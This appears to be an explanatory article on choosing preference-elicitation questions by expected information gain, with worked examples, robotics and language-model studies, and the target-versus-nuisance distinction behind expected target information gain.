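# Choosing questions about human preferences by expected information gain, and the risk of negative transfer

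## What does it mean to choose questions about a person's preferences?

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants by asking questions. Travel agents do this, as do doctors who discuss treatments with patients. In research, the questioner is usually a computer program, called the learner, that has to recommend or decide something on the person's behalf. Answering questions takes time and patience, so the learner can ask only a few, and the choice of questions matters a good deal. The standard approach, which comes from Bayesian statistics, is to ask the question whose answer is expected to be most informative.

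A program that makes decisions for someone needs that person's utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how good it would be for them. Much else about a decision, such as which treatments exist and how often they work, is the same for everybody, but Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that utilities vary widely from user to user and that people find their own very hard to assess. Asking people to describe their preferences doesn't solve this problem. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give the example of a user who says they enjoy reading about tennis. The user might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their serve, and a few sample articles would not show whether they would also like tennis satire.

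People also leave out preferences they could easily have stated. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols, and a patient who wants plain advice. Both ask an AI assistant how to treat lower back pain, and neither says what kind of answer they want. In the paper's experiments, each task came with 20 to 30 criteria that might matter, but the average simulated user cared about only two to four, so a learner that picks questions at random will mostly ask about criteria the person doesn't care about.

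The learner rarely needs the whole utility function. Boutilier points out that an outcome's utility doesn't affect the decision if the outcome can't happen in the case at hand, and that learning some of the other utilities would improve the decision too little to justify the effort. This is why choosing questions is a problem in its own right.

### What a question looks like

The simplest kind of question asks which of two items a person prefers. Another is an offer that the person accepts or declines. Decision theorists have a precise version called the standard gamble, which assigns a utility of 1 to the best possible outcome and 0 to the worst. The learner asks whether the person would rather have an intermediate outcome for certain or a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability 0.5 and the worst otherwise. Someone who chooses the certain outcome has placed its utility at 0.5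 or above, and the learner can narrow down the value by changing the odds. Everyday yes/no questions also provide information about preferences, but less precisely. Li and colleagues give the example "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"

Open questions, such as what someone does in their free time and why, can bring out things the learner would never have thought to ask about. But a method that calculates with probabilities needs a list of possible answers and how likely each one is, which free text doesn't provide. Most of the theory therefore assumes a short list of possible answers, often just two. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), open questions far outperformed pairwise comparisons when a language model predicted the user's preferences from the answers. The study's own Bayesian predictor did better still, but it could not take open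 answers as input.

A learner can choose all its questions in advance or choose each one based on the answers so far. A questionnaire takes the first approach, as does a written prompt in which the user has one chance to describe what they want. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) call the first approach static design and the second adaptive design. They judge adaptive design to be usually more effective, since each choice can draw on earlier results.

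The benefit of adapting questions to a person's answers depends on the problem. When two users answered the same question differently, Bose and colleagues' system changed its next question 39–62% of the time, compared with 0–28% for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward at the end). But most of the system's advantage came from using information about how preferences correlate across the population, and adapting the questions reduced their number by about one per conversation. Asking questions can also make responses worse: in an earlier evaluation of leading language models that Bose and colleagues cite, 29% of attempts to elicit preferences led to a final response that fit the user worse than a generic one.

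### From a preference to an answer, and back again

To learn anything from an answer, the learner needs a response model, which is the probability it assumes for each answer given the question and the person's hidden characteristics. Boutilier uses a simple one, in which people answer wrongly at a fixed rate (3% in the experiments) however hard the question is. This is convenient but not very realistic, because people seldom answer wrongly when one option is far better and waver when the two are close.

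The logistic model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, has this property. Write d for the utility of option A minus the utility of option B. Then

P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose a canteen app is learning its customers' preferences, and one diner values the curry 1 unit more than the soup. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that she picks the curry is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. It would be 0.5 if she valued the dishes equally, and about 0.95 if the gap were 3 units. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. Developers now use it to train the reward models that steer language models towards responses people prefer.

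Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on decisions with preference data, observes that we usually can't put a number on the reward from a recommended meal, but we can offer a person a choice of meals and see which one they take.

The app doesn't know the diner's utilities, so it uses the model and Bayes' rule to infer them from the diner's answers. Suppose there are only two kinds of diner. For those who like spicy food, the curry is worth 1 unit more than the soup, and for those who dislike it, the curry is worth 1 unit less. Based on past customers, the app starts with a probability of 0.3 that a new diner likes spicy food. This starting probability is called the prior. The app then asks whether the diner would take the curry over the soup.

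She says yes. A spice-liker says yes with probability 0.73 and a spice-disliker with probability 0.27. Multiply each by its prior:

- likes spice: 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.219
- dislikes spice: 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.189

The two products add up to 0.408, the probability the app assigned to a yes before it asked. Dividing 0.219 by 0.408 gives 0.54, the new probability that she likes spice. Statisticians call this the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next question. If she had said no, the same steps would have lowered the probability from 0.3 to 0.14.

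Real systems track many more than two possibilities. In Boutilier's formulation, the learner keeps a probability density over all possible utility functions, so the rule is the same but uses integrals instead of sums.

### How much did the answer tell?

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. Write θ for the thing the learner wants to know, here whether the diner likes spice. Then

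H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log p(θ),

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and something already certain has an entropy of 0. The app's prior of 0.3 against 0.7 comes to 0.88 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which the learner expects entropy to fall once it hears the answer y:

I(θ; y) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)].

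The E stands for an average over the possible answers, each weighted by the probability the learner gives it. The averaging matters because a single answer can raise entropy. A yes leaves the app less certain than before, at 0.54 against 0.46, because it is evidence against the option the app had rated more likely. A no supports that option and cuts the entropy to 0.58 bits. The weighted average of the two entropies is 0.75 bits, so the question's expected information gain is 0.13 bits.

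Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution Q lies from another distribution P:

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ q(θ) log( q(θ) / p(θ) ).

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. With the posterior as Q and the prior as P, it measures how far an answer moved the learner's beliefs, whether or not the learner became more certain.

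| Answer | Probability of the answer | P(likes spice) afterwards | Entropy afterwards (bits) | KL divergence of posterior from prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| No | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the answers' probabilities, gives 0.13 bits again. The two results always match because, as Rainforth and colleagues explain, the expected fall in entropy, the mutual information and the expected KL divergence from prior to posterior are the same quantity. It is usually called expected information gain, and most learners in this literature use it to rank their questions.

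### Where the approach comes from

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed comparing experiments by the information they could be expected to yield, for cases where the purpose is to gain knowledge. A question to a person is an experiment in this sense, because the questioner controls the wording and observes the reply. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley later made this idea part of a general theory of Bayesian experimental design, presented in an influential 1972 review. Psychologists, physicists and others have used the theory, although the heavy computation it requires limited its use for a long time.

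Work on preferences started from the decision to be made. In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr put a probability distribution over a user's possible utility functions and, at each step, asked the question they expected to improve the final decision most. Two years later, Boutilier objected that looking only one question ahead can be short-sighted.

His illustration has six outcomes arranged in a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes, but the learner doesn't know which two. Each of six risky decisions leads to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and a seventh decision guarantees a fairly good outcome. No single answer gives the learner enough information to prefer a risky decision to the safe one. A learner that values questions one at a time therefore asks nothing and recommends the safe decision, while one that plans several questions ahead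 can identify the pair and make a better recommendation.

Boutilier treated preference elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of making decisions step by step when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's utility function, the actions are questions and final decisions, and the observations are the person's answers. Solving such a problem exactly is usually infeasible, and Boutilier's approximate solver sometimes got stuck in loops or produced nonsensical questions. Many later systems have gone back to choosing one question at a time.

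Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, applied Lindley's measure to pairwise preferences. They showed that learning from choices between two items is a special case of yes/no classification, so a rule for picking informative examples to classify will also pick informative comparisons. They preferred information to decision value largely for practical reasons. The learner may not know in advance what decision its knowledge will be used for, and even when it does, the decision value can be very hard to compute. They also gave a version of their rule that averages over any unknowns in the model that are of no interest in themselves.

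### Informative by whose reckoning?

Every figure in the canteen example is an average under the app's beliefs, including its beliefs about how people answer. If those beliefs about answering are right, the question does no harm on average. The answer raises the log probability the app gives to the truth by an average of 0.31 bits for a diner who likes spice and 0.06 bits for one who dislikes it. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023) explain why this holds in general in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*. When the preference is the only unknown behind the answers and the response model is correct, the expected increase in this log probability is a KL divergence, which can't be negative.

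Suppose a diner dislikes spice but has eaten soup every day this week and wants a change, so she says yes to the curry 60% of the time. The app expects 27% from people like her, a figure that is supposed to average over passing moods but is badly off this week. It still scores the question at 0.13 bits, because it calculates the score from its own expectations rather than her actual behavior. On average, her answers lower the log probability the app assigns to the truth, that she dislikes spice, by 0.24 bits. Sloman and colleagues describe a learner in this position as "better off before learning from data". If the app then plans her dinners, the mistake will affect those plans too.

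## How is the most informative next question found?

The canteen app had only one question to score, but a real learner may have to compare hundreds of thousands. Calculating expected information gain (EIG) directly from its definition as an expected fall in entropy is then awkward, because the learner would have to compute a new posterior and its entropy for every possible answer to every candidate question. Houlsby and colleagues point out that this entropy is usually intractable when a model has many parameters, and notoriously hard to estimate from samples without bias. They avoid this problem by rearranging the formula.

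### Scoring a question by its answers

As an expected KL divergence, EIG is the average log ratio of the posterior to the prior:

EIG = E[ log( p(θ | y) / p(θ) ) ].

By Bayes' rule, p(θ | y) / p(θ) equals p(y | θ) / p(y), so

EIG = E[ log p(y | θ) − log p(y) ] = H(y) − E[ H(y | θ) ].

Here H(y) measures the uncertainty about the answer, and H(y | θ) measures the uncertainty that would remain if θ were known. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) gives the derivation line by line. The new form takes much less computation, because the entropy of a yes/no answer depends on a single probability, however many parameters describe the person. The learner also needs only its current posterior, instead of a new one for every question and answer.

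In the canteen, the app assigns a probability of 0.408 to a yes on the curry question, which gives an entropy of 0.975 bits. Knowing the kind of diner would still leave 0.841 bits, because diners of each kind answer against type 27% of the time. The difference is 0.134 bits, the same EIG as before.

The table adds three more questions the app could ask. The last column shows the score under an older rule, which comes up below.

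| Question | P(yes), likes spice | P(yes), dislikes spice | H(y) | Average entropy given θ | EIG | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry over soup? | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.975 | 0.841 | 0.134 | 0.483 |
| Vindaloo over plain rice? | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.904 | 0.286 | 0.618 | 0.435 |
| Tomato soup over leek soup? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Free dessert over none? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.095 |

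The dessert question is useless because its answer is already known. The question about the two soups is just as useless because neither kind of diner has a preference, even though the answer is completely unpredictable. The vindaloo question is the most informative because the two hypotheses predict opposite answers, each with near certainty. This is why Houlsby and colleagues call their method Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Rules based only on H(y) can't distinguish the vindaloo question from the soup question, and in classification problems they can keep selecting the noisiest examples.

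### Questions nobody can answer

A popular rule in robotics had the same weakness. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that show a person two or more movements and ask which one they prefer. Many such robots chose their questions by volume removal. After an answer, the robot multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the answer. Before any rescaling, the total has shrunk from 1 to P(y), and the missing part is the volume removed. Its expected size is

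1 − Σ P(y)²,

where the sum runs over the possible answers. This depends only on how evenly the predicted answers are spread, so the two soups come top in the table.

Suppose a household robot is learning how fast a person wants it to move when it picks up a plate, and it treats any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Volume removal would split the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A perfect answer would rule out half the possibilities, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

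A worse problem is that the rule always gives the highest possible score to a question with identical options. If a robot shows the same movement K times, the response model gives each option a probability of 1/K, and the score is 1 − 1/K, the maximum with K answers. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the rule had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question tended to get stuck on others. Under EIG, identical options score zero, the minimum.

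### From hypotheses to a question

Few real problems have just two hypotheses, so the learner works with a sample of them. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Draw M hypotheses about the person from the current posterior.
2. For each candidate question, calculate the probability of every answer under each hypothesis, using the response model.
3. Average those probabilities over the hypotheses and take the entropy. Subtract the average of the separate entropies.
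4. Ask the question with the highest score.
5. Update the posterior with the answer and go back to the first step.

If four sampled hypotheses predict a "yes" answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The four separate entropies average 0.60 bits, so the question's expected information gain is 0.40 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues ran this loop on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. They generated 500,000 random questions for each task and simulated 100 people with different preferences. The robot learned faster with EIG than with volume removal on all four tasks. The simulated people also gave fewer answers that went against their own preferences, averaging 2.8 to 3.5 per run with EIG, depending on the task, and 5.1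 to 6.0 with volume removal. This gap arose largely because volume removal picked unusually hard questions, and EIG led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

Letting people say that two options are about equal is another way to reduce wrong answers. The response model then needs a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person notices. With δ set to 1, as in these experiments, someone who values both options equally says "about equal" 46% of the time. Adding this answer made wrong answers rarer under both rules, and EIG still learned faster.

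The team then tested the two rules with 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 people with a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. They rated the EIG questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart with EIG, and the difference was significant in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). After those two tasks, participants compared a movement based on each set of learned preferences and preferred the EIG version (p < 0.05).

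These samples are small, and the study had no group that answered random questions, so it shows that EIG beats volume removal but not how much choosing questions helps. Participants also ranked the task's features beforehand to encourage them to be consistent, which most users would not do. Questions that are easy to answer can still puzzle people. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) warns that people may find questions chosen for their information "arbitrary and misleading".

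### The cost of sampling

EIG contains the logarithm of p(y), which is itself an average over hypotheses. The general-purpose way to estimate EIG is nested Monte Carlo, which *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) describes in full. The learner draws N hypotheses and simulates an answer from each. For every simulated answer, it draws M fresh hypotheses to estimate p(y). With N and M both at 1,000, scoring one candidate question takes about a million evaluations of the response model.

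The estimated score also tends to be too high. The formula subtracts the logarithm of an average, and the logarithm of a noisy estimate of that average is, on average, lower than the true value. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) still lists biased and noisy estimates among the main difficulties of the approach.

Preference questions mostly avoid the worst of this problem because they have so few possible answers. The learner can sum over the answers instead of simulating them, and use the same hypotheses for both averages. A hundred hypotheses and two answers then need only 200 evaluations per question. The bias is now in the opposite direction, because a small sample understates how much the hypotheses disagree. For example, with a single hypothesis there is no disagreement, so every question scores zero.

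Drawing the hypotheses is harder when each one is a neural network. Bıyık and colleagues assumed that a person's reward was a weighted sum of a few features, so a hypothesis was a short list of weights. A network has thousands of weights or more, and sampling from a posterior over all of them takes a lot of computation. Learners commonly use an ensemble instead, training several networks separately on the same answers, usually about five, and treating them as the sample. This sample is small, and every network in it needs more training after each new answer.

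*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes a way to get a real posterior with less computation. Its method, PreferenceEKF, relies on evidence that a network can learn many tasks by changing far fewer numbers than it has weights. The method first trains the network briefly on a few answers, records how the weights move, and uses that record to choose 200 directions. After that, it changes the weights only along those directions. The network in the main experiments has over 4,000 weights, so a table of how their uncertainties relate would have over 16 million entries, compared with 40,000 for the 200 directions.

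An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, updates the estimate after each answer. It uses only the newest answer, whereas the rival methods retrained on all of them. The learner can draw any number of networks from the updated estimate, and Zhou and Biyik drew 100.

In tests on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences at least as well as four rivals and ran about five times faster than an ensemble. It still performed best when every method had only five networks. The researchers also compared expected information gain (EIG) with two other scores, the variance of the networks' predicted answers and the entropy of the prediction. Only EIG did at least as well as random questions with all five methods.

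But PreferenceEKF also matched or beat the other methods when it asked random questions, so part of its lead comes from the better model rather than the questions. Almost all the answers were simulated. When the team used labels from a crowd of human annotators, no method predicted them well, which the team attributed to differences in the annotators' preferences. The filter keeps one best estimate with a spread around it, so it can't represent two groups with opposed preferences.

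### One question at a time, and when to stop

The loop is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next question and ignores the ones after it. Finding the best whole sequence is NP-hard and infeasible for more than a few questions. Bıyık and colleagues defend the greedy choice with a guarantee based on diminishing returns, the idea that an answer adds less the more the learner already knows. Diminishing returns hold on average for a list of questions fixed in advance, but can fail once the learner reacts to particular answers. For example, after the diner said yes to the curry, the app was less certain than before, and asking the same question again would have an EIG of 0.16 bits, up from 0.13. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a learner that adapts its questions.

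In other areas of experimental design, greedy choice can do worse than planning ahead. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) simulates a vehicle that takes two measurements to find the source of a pollutant, with a penalty for every move. The greedy vehicle goes left, where the first measurement will be most informative. The wind then carries the plume to the right, and the vehicle has to follow it. Its expected reward, information minus the movement penalty, is 0.07, compared with 0.15 for a vehicle that plans both measurements together. Greedy choice is probably less of a problem when questioning a person, since asking one question rarely makes the next harder to ask.

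Boutilier's ring of outcomes is also less of a problem for a learner that scores questions by EIG. No single answer in that example could change the decision, but each would still have carried information, so the learner would have kept asking questions. For problems where planning ahead does matter, *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) describes neural networks that choose each experiment based on the results so far, aiming to maximize the total information from the whole sequence.

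Bıyık and colleagues use EIG to decide when the robot should stop asking questions. They give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, in the same units as its information. The robot subtracts the penalty from the EIG and stops when the result is negative for every remaining question. In their simulations, the robot stopped close to the best point on all four tasks, after the team had tuned the size of the penalty on a separate set of simulated users.

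The rule is a sensible default, but it can stop too early. It is presented as optimal, but the proof treats the later questions as fixed in advance. Suppose a diner's favourite is equally likely to be any of four dishes, two curries and two soups. Asking "curry or soup?" yields 1 bit and costs 1.05. Asking whether it is one particular dish yields 0.81 bits and costs 0.85. Every question costs more than it yields, so the rule stops at once. But if the app asks "curry or soup?" and then asks about one dish from the right pair, it gains 2 bits for a total cost of 1.90.

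*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler criterion that ignores cost. The learner stops when the volume of its remaining uncertainty, measured by the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, falls below a threshold.

### Building the question directly

All this assumes a list of candidate questions to search. With 500 items there are 124,750 possible pairs, and the learner may have to score them all before each question. Several groups have tried to construct a good question instead.

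*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) represents the person and the items as points in a space, where people prefer the items nearest to them. Its method, Info-Synth, builds a pair of items in three steps. It first puts the midpoint of the pair at the learner's current estimate of the person, which makes the two answers equally likely. It then lines the pair up with the direction in which the learner is most uncertain. Finally, it searches for the best distance between the two items, which is quick because only one number varies. The first step maximises H(y), and the other two keep the average entropy given θ low.

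The distance depends on the response model. With the logistic model and a constant noise level, items further apart are always easier to choose between. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) derives a similar result for rewards that are weighted sums of features: the ideal options have the same estimated reward and lie as far apart as possible. Nadagouda and colleagues think this is wrong about people, who also struggle to compare things with nothing in common. In their response model the noise grows with the distance between the person and each item:

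P(chooses p) = Φ( (b − a) / (σ₀ √(a² + b²)) ).

Here a and b are the squared distances from the person to items p and q, σ₀ sets the noise level, and Φ can be the logistic function from before. Suppose the person is 1 unit from the midpoint, on p's side, and σ₀ is 0.5. The person chooses p with probability 0.63 if each item is 0.1 units from the midpoint, 0.88 if each is 1 unit away, and 0.63 again if each is 10 units away.

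Whether a pair of very different options makes an easy or a hard question depends on the response model the designer chose. EIG can't be used to settle this, because calculating it requires assuming a response model. Bıyık and colleagues say that their own method is limited by the accuracy of its model of the person.

Info-Synth did well in the tests, most of which used simulated answers. It performed about as well as an older synthesis method when answers were almost noise-free and clearly better when they were noisier, though the older method was not built for this response model. Often the learner can ask only about existing items, and replacing each ideal item with its nearest neighbour can make the pair less informative. The team therefore uses the ideal pair to filter the real ones and calculates EIG only for those that pass. On a dataset of text summaries, this approach predicted one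 annotator's choices about as well as scoring every pair did, and took much less time.

Choosing questions for robots needs another approach, because each candidate is a whole movement that has to be generated. *CRED* (2026) samples hypotheses about the person's preferences, keeps a varied subset, works out the best movement under each one, and scores every pair of these movements by EIG. Each option is therefore a movement that some plausible person would want. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) has people compare the behaviour of the latest learned controller with that of alternatives, including earlier versions. As the controller improves, people should increasingly prefer the latest version.

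### Getting more than one bit

A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, however well the learner chooses the question. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tried richer questions for learning which words people find positive and which negative. This is closer to a shared judgement than a personal preference, but the method of choosing questions is the same. The simplest question asks for the label of one word. A selection question shows several words and asks for the most positive, or the most negative, along with its label. A ranking question asks the person to put all the words in order and mark where the positive ones end. With four words, there are 24 possible orders and five places for the mark, so a ranking question has 120 possible answers and its answer carries at most 6.9 bits.

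Richer questions make the search harder. A list of 5,000 words contains about 26 trillion sets of four, so the learner builds each set greedily, at each step adding the word that most raises the estimated EIG.

The team simulated the answers using ratings from real people. They measured response times in a separate study, with 83 participants for selection and 63 for ranking. The last column below shows the number of questions multiplied by the time each one takes.

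| Question type | Most an answer can carry (bits) | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Seconds per question | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 |
| Select from four words | 3 | 468 | 6.5 | 51 |
| Rank four words | 6.9 | 191 | 17.3 | 55 |

Ranking cuts the number of questions by 85%, but each question takes about four times as long, so ranking four words ends up slightly slower than selection. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the type of question by expected bits per second. By that measure, ranking ten words at a time was best. The best selection questions offered three words, since the extra information from larger sets didn't make up for the extra time. These results depend on the interface. Under different assumed response times, the best question was to pick one of two words.

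## How does the score change when only part of the answer's cause matters?

Expected information gain (EIG) counts everything the learner finds out from an answer, which is more than most learners need. Suppose a canteen app offers a diner curry and she turns it down. She may dislike spicy food, she may have had curry yesterday, or she may have misread the menu because the queue was long. The app needs to learn whether she dislikes spicy food, because that will still matter next week. It doesn't need a good estimate of how carefully she read the menu today, but it has to account for careless reading because that changes her answers.

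### Target and nuisance parameters

Statisticians deal with this by dividing the unknowns in two. The target parameter, θ, is what the learner wants to know about the person, such as a stable preference. The nuisance parameter, ψ, is anything else that affects the answers. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm, 2026) describes the aim as finding observations that are mainly informative about the target, whatever the value of the nuisance parameter.

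Whether an unknown is a target or a nuisance depends on the learner's purpose. How much someone cares about cost is a nuisance for an assistant learning what they enjoy, but it's the target for a shop setting its prices. The target also doesn't have to be a separate variable in the model. An app might track a diner's utility for each of 40 dishes just to identify her favourite. Doumbouya and colleagues treat the target in general as something the learner could calculate from the full list of unknowns.

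Attention is a common nuisance parameter in human feedback research. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each annotator a number for how closely their choices follow the underlying reward, and some newer models let this number vary with context. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each chatbot user is when comparing two responses, so that developers can filter out casual feedback. Its model assumes each user's attentiveness is constant, though the paper suggests people may read less carefully when responses are long.

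If attention never varied, a learner could mostly do without a separate parameter for it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that attention shared by all questions only rescales the preferences, without changing their order. Attention that varies between questions is a bigger problem. Suppose someone values A 1 unit above B, and B 1 unit above C, so A is worth 2 units more than C. In the logistic model, these differences are the log odds of her choices. If she compares A with B and B with C carefully, but gives only half her attention to A and C, the log odds for that last pair fall from 2 to 1. All three log odds are then 1, which no set of utilities for A, B and C can produce. The same paper also allows for a term that favours an option for its position, prominence or default status, regardless of its value to the person.

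All this assumes that people have stable preferences, which psychologists have long doubted. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose a safer bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one. One interpretation is that people construct their preferences on the spot. Another, from *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026), is that someone who slightly prefers the safer bet might choose it 80% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time, simply because naming a price is noisier than choosing.

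The team reanalysed 747 experiments, and in roughly 70–80% of them the safer option did better in choices than in valuations. But even under the strongest assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 20% of the experiments in one dataset and 12% in the other were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. The second dataset also linked each person's choices to their valuations. With these links, and assuming normally distributed preferences and noise, the team rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data, but the deviations had no consistent direction. O'Donoghue and colleagues say such a rejection could mean that the preferences were unstable or that the assumptions about noise were wrong. A learner that models a person with a stable θ and a changeable ψ therefore makes an assumption that the answers alone can't confirm.

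### Averaging over what doesn't matter

The full response model gives the probability of an answer y to a question x when both parameters are known, p(y | x, θ, ψ). To learn about θ alone, the learner needs the probability of the answer given θ, without knowing ψ. This is the target likelihood:

p(y | x, θ) = Σ p(ψ | θ) p(y | x, θ, ψ),

where the sum runs over the possible values of ψ, and becomes an integral if ψ is continuous. The weights p(ψ | θ) are the learner's own beliefs about the nuisance parameter. They can depend on θ, for instance if the learner thinks that people who badly want something care less about its price.

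Statisticians have long removed nuisance parameters by integrating over them. Most discussion of this technique concerns the analysis of data already collected, and Golchi and Hagar (2025) note in *Bayesian Design of Experiments in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* that the design of experiments has received less attention.

Some methods average over nuisances without a parameter for them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data. It proves that standard preference learning implicitly combines contexts using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. A target likelihood at least makes the weights explicit, so people can check them.

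With the target likelihood in hand, the learner can score a question by the mutual information between θ and the answer:

ETIG(x) = I(θ; y) = H(y) − E[ H(y | θ) ].

Sloman and colleagues call this expected target information gain, or ETIG. The 2023 version of their paper was about carrying knowledge from one task to another, so it called θ the transferable parameter and ψ the task-specific parameter, and the T in ETIG stood for "transferable". The 2024 version calls them the target and nuisance parameters and treats transfer between tasks as a special case, but the quantity is the same. Engineers also use it, and Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026) call it targeted expected information gain in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*.

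The formula looks just like the one for EIG, and the difference lies in when the learner takes the average over ψ. For ETIG, the learner first averages the answer probabilities over ψ and then calculates the entropy, so uncertainty about ψ counts as noise. For EIG, it calculates a separate entropy for every combination of θ and ψ and averages those. The two scores are related by

EIG(x) = ETIG(x) + I(ψ; y | θ).

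The last term is the information the answer would give about ψ if θ were already known, which Sloman and colleagues call expected likelihood information gain (ELIG). It can't be negative, so ETIG is never larger than EIG.

ETIG takes more computation because the learner needs an extra average over ψ for every value of θ. In their preference experiment, Sloman and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of θ and ψ, with 100 values of ψ for each pair's inner average. This required about a million evaluations of the response model per question, even with only yes-or-no answers.

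### What would you pay for it?

Suppose an assistant wants to know how much a person wants a service, such as grocery delivery. It can ask whether they would pay a price x of 0, 1 or 2. The probability of a yes is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(ψx − θ)).

Here θ is how much the person wants the service, and ψ is how much cost matters to them in this setting. Sloman and colleagues use the same formula in their preference experiment, where ψ may stand for how accurately a person perceives the options.

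The assistant believes that θ is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Whatever θ is, it believes that ψ is 1 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1. There are then four kinds of people, and the response model gives each a probability of saying yes:

| Price x | θ = 0, ψ = 1 | θ = 0, ψ = 3 | θ = 2, ψ = 1 | θ = 2, ψ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
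| 2 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.018 |

Take the question at price 1. The target likelihood of a yes is

- θ = 0: 0.9 × 0.269 + 0.1 × 0.047 = 0.247
- θ = 2: 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.685

Since the two values of θ are equally likely, the overall probability of a yes is the average of its probabilities under each value, which is 0.466. The entropy of the answer is 0.997 bits. If θ were known, the entropy would be 0.806 bits for θ = 0 and 0.899 bits for θ = 2, which average 0.853. The ETIG is 0.997 − 0.853 = 0.144 bits.

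To compute the EIG, the assistant needs the entropies of the four separate probabilities at price 1. Three of them are 0.840 bits, because 0.269 and 0.731 are equally far from one half, and the entropy for 0.047 is 0.275 bits. Weighted by how likely each kind of person is, the entropies average 0.812 bits, so the EIG is 0.997 − 0.812 = 0.185 bits.

The same steps give the scores for the other two prices:

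| Price x | P(yes) if θ = 0 | P(yes) if θ = 2 | H(y) | Average entropy given θ | ETIG (bits) | Average entropy given θ and ψ | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.764 | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.129 |
| 1 | 0.247 | 0.685 | 0.997 | 0.853 | 0.144 | 0.812 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.452 | 0.855 | 0.743 | 0.112 | 0.695 | 0.160 |

The assistant asks about price 1, the best question by either score. A yes raises the probability that the person wants the service (θ = 2) from 0.5 to 0.74, and a no lowers it to 0.29.

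EIG and ETIG rank the other two questions differently. When the service is free, cost drops out of the formula, so the answer gives no information about ψ and the two scores are equal. At price 2, 30% of the EIG is information about how heavily cost weighs. If price 1 weren't available, an assistant using EIG would ask about price 2, while one using ETIG would ask whether the person would take the service for free.

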